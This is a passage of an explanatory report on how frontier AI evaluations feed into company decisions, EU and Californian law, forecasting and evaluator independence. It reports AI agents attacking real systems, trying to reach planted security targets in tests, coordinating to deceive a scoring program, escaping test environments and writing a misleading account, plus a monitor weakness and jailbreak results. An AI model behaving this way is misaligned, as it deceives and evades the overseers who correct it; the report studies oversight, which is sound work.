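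Ngo's distinction between events and evaluations is less clear in practice, because the most important incidents happened during evaluations, in ways that nobody had planned. The Hugging Face attack showed that the danger was real, and OpenAI used it to design a test of whether its next model would behave the same way. The test took the hardest tasks from the original benchmark and put tempting targets in the security systems around them, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original set-up, while Astra never did. OpenAI used this result as part of its argument that Astra was safe enough to release.

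A company also can't wait for an incident if the first one might be a disaster. Anthropic added its safeguards against biological weapons to Opus 4 before anyone was known to have built such a weapon with AI. OpenAI had begun strengthening its biology protections by June 2025, when it saw that its models were nearing the High level, and it first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026. All these steps came before the incidents of that summer, so companies do sometimes act on tests alone. But the steps were mostly extra safeguards, and the pauses and the cancelled release came only after models had attacked real systems. There are too few cases, nearly all at two companies, to tell how much of that difference is due to the incidents and how much to the models becoming more dangerous.

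### Has a test ever stopped a model?

Evaluations have led companies to block, postpone and constrain models. OpenAI blocked GPT-6.1 because of its internal tests, and it postponed Astra and limited its use. Anthropic had placed constraints on Opus 4 more than a year earlier. There is less evidence that outside evaluators have had this effect. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour wrote that he believed no model had ever been "blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment" because of external evaluations.

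No public record seems to show a company cancelling or postponing a release because of an outsider's result, perhaps partly because such a case would be hard to see. METR published its reports on o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the days those models came out, after the companies had decided to release them. If METR had found something alarming and the developer had spent another month fixing it, the public might have noticed only a later launch. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a company decides on release. An outside tester who contributes to that cycle may improve a model without blocking its release.

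The evidence is firmer that outside tests have led companies to change their safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. By combining them with another attack, the testers could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way round them.

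OpenAI's fix was specific, public and explicitly credited to outsiders, as the Belfer researchers' rule requires. It doesn't refute Alfour's claim about models before deployment, because the testers found the flaws in a product already on sale. The problem was also easy to act on, because the testers could demonstrate a working attack, OpenAI's engineers could repair the flaws quickly, and nobody had to give up a launch. If testers find that a model is generally too deceptive or too good at biology, the company has much less it can repair and may have to choose between delaying the launch and accepting a known risk.

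Outside testers are also less likely than a company's own staff to see a model while the company can still make that choice. When OpenAI announced that outsiders would test Astra, it was already pausing some of the work because of its internal results.

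## Do governments and forecasters use the results?

Outside evaluators rarely get a government to act on a particular finding. The Belfer researchers traced only one of 211 adverse findings to binding action. But officials can also require testing by law or run their own tests, and forecasters can use results without having any influence over a model's release.

By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that deal with tests of frontier models. None sets a test result that a model must achieve before release. The table compares the two European texts with California's main law.

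| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary | Law |
| Testing | Developers must test, including with adversarial attacks | Signatories must test with state-of-the-art methods | Developers must follow their own published framework |
| Reporting | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | A full report to the AI Office before release | A public summary of results by the day of release |
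| Outside testers | No mention | Signatories must use them, with two exemptions | Developers must say how far they used them |
| Holding a model back | No set condition | If the company judges the risk unacceptable | Only if the company's own framework says so |

### What the laws attach to a result

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities and reach are great enough to harm people across the Union. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks. A company that found a dangerous ability would therefore have to act, but the article doesn't specify what action to take or how strong the ability must be to require it.

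The *Code of Practice* (2025), which a company can follow to show that it complies, comes closer to a rule about release. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself, but it must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

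The code also requires signatories to tell the AI Office, before release, why they consider the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Reed and colleagues couldn't find this in any of the 2025 system cards they studied. The office receives the full explanation, and the public gets a summary where necessary.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. A company that doesn't sign must comply with Article 55 in some other way.

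People disagree about whether the EU AI Act requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that it obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). NPR had reported that the Act only recommends this. Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside testers, so the clearest requirement is in the EU's code of practice. Even developers that sign the code can skip outside testing if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

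The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, makes companies' own promises enforceable by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds, the safeguards that follow from its test results, and how it reviews those results when deciding on a release. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the Governor of California (2025).

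If a company's framework promised to stop work at a certain level of ability, the state could penalise it for continuing. But the company can remove the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks as vague as Stelling and colleagues found them.

SB 53 also treats incidents differently from test results. A developer must normally report a critical incident to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exclusion spares officials reports of behaviour that testers deliberately provoked, but they may learn of a serious test result only from a summary.

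Legislators in both American states had tried to go further. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, contained a similar ban. Neither ban specified an evaluation score, so developers would still have made the first judgement about risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 is "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

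California has since required a state agency to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to do this, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. As the trade news site CIO Dive describes them, the two laws cover who may test and on what terms, but not what a company must do after a bad result.

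The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR took the accord as a sign that the government would not regulate for now.

OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading companies to include outside evaluators in their development process. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says such evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants rules that make companies fix the faults evaluators find and say who is responsible for doing so. She fears that without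 such rules, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

### Europe's first months of enforcement

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. It had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A bad test result could in principle contribute to such a decision, but the unit that would evaluate the models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*,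 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent evaluations, security and post-release monitoring among the subjects. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself.

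In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about models that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

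In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The strongest enforcement so far has followed incidents rather than test scores, as did the companies' training pauses that summer. Test results may still matter in the proceedings. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and in that case a company would have to show what it had tested and concluded. The companies might use the AI Act's research exemptions in their defence.

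In a November open letter to European leaders, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. Until it can, the code's rule about acceptable risk will depend heavily on the company's own tests and how it reports them.

### When a government runs the test

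A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the company's account. OpenAI fixed the flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, although no law required it to.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also used a CAISI evaluation to warn that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

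The government had a stake in this result. President Trump had instructed CAISI, in his AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models, and the administration wanted other countries to adopt American ones. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other testers can check the findings. A company choosing a model for its agents also has good reason to care about a 12-fold difference, whatever the government's motive for measuring it. The comparison doesn't show that the American models were safe enough for that company's purposes.

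### Forecasting without a release decision

Forecasters use evaluations to estimate how quickly AI will improve. One of the main measures they use is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

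METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve to the results:

P = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here P is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the curve from 0 to 1 used earlier for test questions. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about an hour by early 2025.

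The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used this trend for its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In one method, the forecasters estimate what horizon an AI would need to match a leading company's best programmers. They then work out how many doublings separate the current horizon from that one and how long each will take, adjusting for AI speeding up its own development.

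A simplified example shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the current horizon is one hour and the target is a month of work, or 167 hours, which is about 7.4 doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach the target in about 52 months, compared with about 30 if each takes four. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, they would reach it in about 38 months. The AI Futures Project allowed for this kind of acceleration. With the 10 per cent reduction, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 70 months, so models would reach any target within six years. Past measurements can't establish that the acceleration will continue.

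The forecast depends much less on the exact current horizon. If METR's figure were double the true value, the forecast date would move by only seven months, assuming a constant seven-month doubling time. An error that size could easily put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold. A measurement can therefore be too rough for a release decision but good enough for a forecast over several years, if the error stays about the same from model to model. If evaluators change how they count runs in which a model cheated, they can create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

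The measurement also becomes less reliable as models approach the limit of METR's tasks. In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR doubted that the upper figure reflected the model's real ability, and said it had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any METR has measured. The curve still gives an estimate, but one that depends increasingly on the curve's assumed shape. Unless METR adds longer tasks, forecasters then have the least reliable data about the most capable models. Longer tasks cost more because people have to do them first.

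The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed experts on how evaluation results would change their forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected no model to do this until after 2030, but a test that the institute arranged with SecureBio, a non-profit, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so.

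The survey gives officials an estimate of how much the test result matters, which the score alone does not provide. That estimate may be too high. The small Boston trial later found no clear benefit for novices, so the experts may have read too much into success on a written test.

### What readers do with a chart

METR says that it evaluates models partly to inform the public, and officials also receive this kind of information. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on advances in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The forum's members can use such briefings when they advise on rules and enforcement, though none of them could stop a release. People who plan schools, train police or invest in computer security have their own decisions to make, and no single recommendation from an evaluator would suit them all.

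Leicht accepts that evaluations are useful for policy and says safety rules would often be a blunt instrument without them. He objects, though, that when nobody says what should follow from a result, each side can interpret it as it likes. Events in 2026 give this objection some support. The open letter to European leaders cited attacks on European systems and the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos as grounds for full enforcement. The Trump administration had access to much the same evidence and chose a voluntary accord. But the two sides also disagree about regulation and economic competition, so a clearer test might not have made them agree.

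Time horizons can be read in the same way. Someone who expects rapid change will point to the steady doubling. A sceptic can answer that success half the time is little use to most employers, and that software tasks with automatic scoring are tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues partly answered the first objection by also calculating the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, which was roughly a fifth of the 50 per cent length but grew at a similar rate. With both figures, a reader can still doubt that the models are useful today, but the trend on these tasks is harder to dispute.

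*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how little a test might move people who have already taken sides. The study brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for the questions that would change their minds most and could be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5 per cent, or roughly one percentage point.

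The participants agreed on each question's wording beforehand and said what they would conclude from each answer, so Leicht's problem of two readings can explain only part of the remaining gap. They mostly disagreed about things that no test before 2030 would settle, and attaching a recommendation to the result wouldn't have changed that.

Informing the public is therefore a good reason to test when readers are undecided and the result could affect their decisions, but a weaker one when they are mostly committed opponents. If legislators want a duty to depend on a test result, someone has to state which result would trigger it. The EU code and SB 53 mostly leave that to the companies.

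## Can evaluators report results that companies dislike?

Evaluators have published results that companies would dislike. In its review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, METR (2026) wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing survey answer as a "no". METR published a second review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to its report, but told readers to refer to the first.

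METR could be this specific because Anthropic had shown it unpublished material. Outside evaluators need a company's cooperation at almost every stage of their work, which lets the company influence what the public learns.

### What the company controls

Before a release, only the developer has the model. Unless a regulator uses legal powers like those of the EU's AI Office, the developer decides who may test the model, when and in how much depth, and whether they get a version without safeguards. An early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, described METR's tests before release as informal and said companies had not yet formally committed to providing access. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, writes that its members bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

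Evaluators often get very little time. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before the release, but SecureBio got four and cut back what it tested. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Short deadlines weaken reassuring results most, because testers who find nothing in four days may have run out of time.

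Confidentiality limits who can check the work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Other METR employees may not know which developer their colleagues are working with.

The company may also have a say in what the evaluator publishes. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports for the company's approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not veto METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered all four, and they saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the project for any reason without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether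 a fifth company took part and left.

The four companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details about themselves. METR promised to mention a deletion only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It has often said that such deletions changed nothing important. For example, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and said none of it had affected the conclusions. Such disclosures are useful, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

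Evaluators can use technical methods to keep a company from seeing their test questions. In an ordinary test, the evaluator sends its questions to the company's computers, where the company could read them and train its next model on them. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that kept the questions secret from Google and the model's weights secret from AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also used a private set of questions in a separate evaluation of harmful content. These methods make it harder for a company to prepare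 for a test, but the company still decides whether the test takes place.

### Money and staff

METR takes no payment for evaluating companies' models but gets free use of them. According to its website, most of its funding comes from donations, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office.

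METR estimated that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that companies normally charge for, at OpenAI's expense. A small charity could hardly afford that much. METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, so it would lose more than the chance to test new models if it fell out with a company. According to NPR, METR admits that free use and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

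Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for the market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry that pays fair wages. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also turns down other grants and investments from organisations it expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

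Under Apollo's rule, a company owes the fee for a contract whatever Apollo finds, but a company that dislikes the result can hire someone else next time. METR has no fee to lose, but a dissatisfied company can deny it access in the future. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be.

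Government institutes don't need the companies' money, but they answer to politicians, as the American tests of DeepSeek showed. The UK institute also needs the companies' permission to test an unreleased model.

Evaluators and companies also hire from the same small group of people. METR's *Careers* page offers salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and METR's founder came from OpenAI. METR disclosed in one report that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. An evaluator may find it hard to accuse a friend's team of negligence, though these ties don't show that anyone softened a result.

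### Fear of offence and the pull of attention

METR is unusually frank about how these relationships affected its 2026 risk report. It offered companies the silent exit partly to stay on good terms with them, and it contested relatively few of their deletions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, though a careful editor might have cut such a claim anyway. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer or regulator might want them.

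Evaluators also have a reason to publish alarming results, which attract attention. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article by the campaign group Secure AI Now, called METR's time-horizon chart the most closely watched metric in AI. It used METR's risk report to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation. According to METR's *Updates*, donors promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The donors may have had many reasons, but an organisation that studies loss of control would probably find it harder to raise that much if it kept reporting little cause for concern.

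Evaluators' desire for attention and their need to keep access to models do not necessarily cancel out. A test showing that a model is remarkably good at hacking brings attention to the evaluator and also advertises the model, so neither the evaluator nor the company has much reason to play it down. A report that a particular company monitors its models badly would also attract attention, but the evaluator could lose its access. Evaluators who give in to these pressures are therefore likely to exaggerate what models can do and go easy on individual companies.

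METR's risk report partly fits this pattern. It concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. None of the companies would welcome this conclusion, but the report did not single one out. By contrast, METR's review of Opus 4.6 criticised one company in detail, but found the risk from the model very low.

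### Evaluators inside the company

In most outside tests of frontier models, evaluators have sent requests to a model through an interface and read the replies. Such a test can't show whether the company would notice if one of its agents misbehaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues for placing evaluators in the company's offices with much the same access as an employee who does similar safety work. The evaluators could use internal models, inspect monitoring systems and training environments, and read agents' records and incident reports. They could also interview staff, attend meetings and follow internal messages.

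METR has taken part in at least three exercises of this kind.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | OpenAI, report of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One person from METR | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research | One from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days | Three weeks |
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | The system that monitors for misaligned agents |
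| Main finding | Several unknown weaknesses | Coordinated attempts by agents to deceive the test's scoring program | Several unknown weaknesses |

At Anthropic, the evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel internal agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the same model through an interface would have had almost no chance of finding it.

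The Hugging Face investigation was more restricted. OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI deleted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. But the investigators couldn't question the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also had no direct access to some infrastructure data. There was too much material to read in the time available, so they had to use AI agents, mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. One of these agents wrote a misleading account that did not make clear how deceptive an attacker's behaviour had been.

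Readers of the *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about OpenAI's role. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI controlled the text and future access. Another noted that OpenAI had planned for only two days of work but invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. OpenAI was willing to let outsiders learn more about the attack, but within limits that it set.

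Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that outside evaluators produce useful results now that companies have promised to let them in. The Hugging Face case illustrates the difference between access and evidence. During six days in OpenAI's offices, the investigators obtained transcripts in which agents discussed how to cheat. These are good evidence of what the agents did that week, but the investigators couldn't determine from the visit whether agents had behaved the same way at other times, or whether the main model would do so again under slightly different conditions. When a company announces that it has embedded evaluators, readers still need to know which questions those evaluators could answer.

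Dario Amodei said in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest. METR has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, and reviews of two parts of the company's August risk report.

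OpenAI hosted the second three-week exercise, then agreed in November to Apollo's four-month stay. Charnock and colleagues want the arrangement to be continuous, because companies keep changing their models and monitoring systems. An evaluator who approved a monitor in March might know nothing about the version that replaced it in May.

Charnock and colleagues also want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could delete sensitive information but not merely embarrassing findings, and the evaluator would state whether any deletion affected the conclusions. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give the evaluator a reason. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, serious unresolved problems would go to the board, and the company would publish what it planned to fix. These terms would remove most of the weaknesses in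 METR's early agreements. But Charnock and colleagues also suggest that, to limit legal and reputational risks, a contract could let a company withdraw before publication. A company could use such a clause to suppress the findings that most needed publishing.

### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, and to say how much of their conclusion rests on trust. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels".

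At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, depend less on the company's word, and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would take even less on trust at level 3, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level 3 or level 4.

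The levels would help readers compare claims that now sound alike. METR's 2026 risk report has some features of level 2, since it covered companies' internal use of AI and drew on a lot of confidential information. But METR still relied on the companies for much of that information, so it could not guarantee that it would have caught a company that deliberately misled it.

Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the American accounting regulator oversees the firms that check companies' books. Many contributors to the proposal work for AVERI, METR, Apollo or similar groups, which would gain work and influence from it but would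 also be subject to these inspections.

### Cooperation and legal powers

Developers reply that outsiders can't test well without their help. The Frontier Model Forum points out that internal teams know their own systems deeply and that few outside organisations are qualified to do this work. It sees outside assessments as a complement to internal ones. The flaw METR found at Anthropic supports this view, because METR needed to understand how the company's systems fitted together. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

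Companies also have reason to be careful about whom they let in. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites evaluators also risks bad publicity that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage companies from taking part. This is also an argument for requiring assessments by law, since every developer would then face the same risk.

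Regulators in other industries combine expertise and close contact with legal powers. Inspectors from America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside power stations and rely on the operators' knowledge, but operators can't send them away over an unwelcome finding. If the commission issues a notice of violation, the operator may dispute it, but must normally reply in writing to explain what went wrong, what it has done about it and when it will fully comply.

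Bank supervision strikes a similar balance. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office in the bank and read-only access to the relevant systems. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. US regulators can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

AI evaluators mostly have no right to inspect a company or to get a response to their findings. The White House accord promises an outside auditor, but it is voluntary, and companies documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 serious findings in the Belfer study. Nuclear and bank inspectors can compare what they see with detailed rules built up over decades. Nobody has agreed on equivalent rules for how deceptive a model may be or how reliably a company must monitor it, so it is hard to write a law that tells a company what to fix. A law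 could still require companies to let qualified evaluators in, allow them to publish, and respond publicly to their findings.

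## What should an evaluation be able to inform?

Even evaluators with a legal right to enter a company and publish their findings would need tests whose results someone can act on. One way to design such a test is to start with the decision it should inform.

Suppose a system card contains this line: "The model solved 46 per cent of our professional-level hacking challenges, which is below our threshold." This example is invented, but real system cards contain similar lines. A reader can't tell what the threshold is, what the company would have done above it, or whether a criminal with the same model would do better than the testers did.

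### Six things to settle before the test

To make the line useful, the company would have to settle six things before it ran the test. They come from several different proposals.

1. The decision, and who makes it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want a description detailed enough for the decision-maker to be accountable for the outcome. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.
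2. The options. This requirement comes from decision theory. In the earlier release example, a test that was worthless when the company could only release or withhold its model became useful once it could also restrict access.
3. The result that would favour each option. Ngo wanted tests to mark a point at which people will act, and the STREAM standard asks companies what evidence would have changed their conclusion.
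4. The assumptions that connect the score to real harm. Barnett and Thiergart have made the fullest proposal about these.
5. The error rates. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in uplift studies a miss is more costly than a false alarm. They want each study to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.
6. The date by which the decision-maker needs an answer. METR found that safety frameworks usually set a timetable for testing, but a large trial with human participants can take months. A company that has three weeks must choose a faster test or postpone the decision. It should also say what it will do if the answer is late or unclear.

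In the example, the chief executive has to decide by 1 March whether to release the model to everyone, release it with its advanced hacking abilities restricted to vetted security professionals, or hold it back. If the results are late or unclear, she holds the model back until they are ready.

### Stating the assumptions

When a company infers from a low score that its model is safe, it relies on assumptions that it seldom writes down. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three that apply to any existing model:

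- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task.
- The testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

The second assumption would be false in the example if the model were bad at breaking into computers but excellent at writing emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. A criminal could then get into a company's network without most of the skills the challenges test.

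Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for companies that use today's tests to forecast the dangers of future models. Such a company watches for a precursor, an ability it expects to appear before the dangerous one. It has to assume that the precursor must come first, and that the dangerous ability takes enough further training to appear that testers can notice the precursor in time. But no method exists for predicting how large that gap will be, or whether there will be one.

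They want regulators to make developers publish and justify each of their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were missing or inadequate. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as Alfour wants.

Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify several of the assumptions about models acting on their own, so a regulator who applied their proposed rule literally to that risk would have to halt frontier development now. A government unwilling to do so could still require the list, which would burden companies little and help critics find weak points. In the example, an outside expert could raise the problem of stolen passwords without seeing any test questions.

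OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also asks testers to state whether their results support a claim about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. To find a model's best performance, testers should use the strongest tools and largest budget that a capable user might plausibly have. To compare models, they should keep the conditions fixed. The 46 per cent in the example came from a standard set-up with one attempt at each challenge, which is fair for comparing models but understates what a determined criminal could achieve. When the company repeats the test with tools and a budget that an organised gang could afford, the model solves 62 per cent of the challenges.

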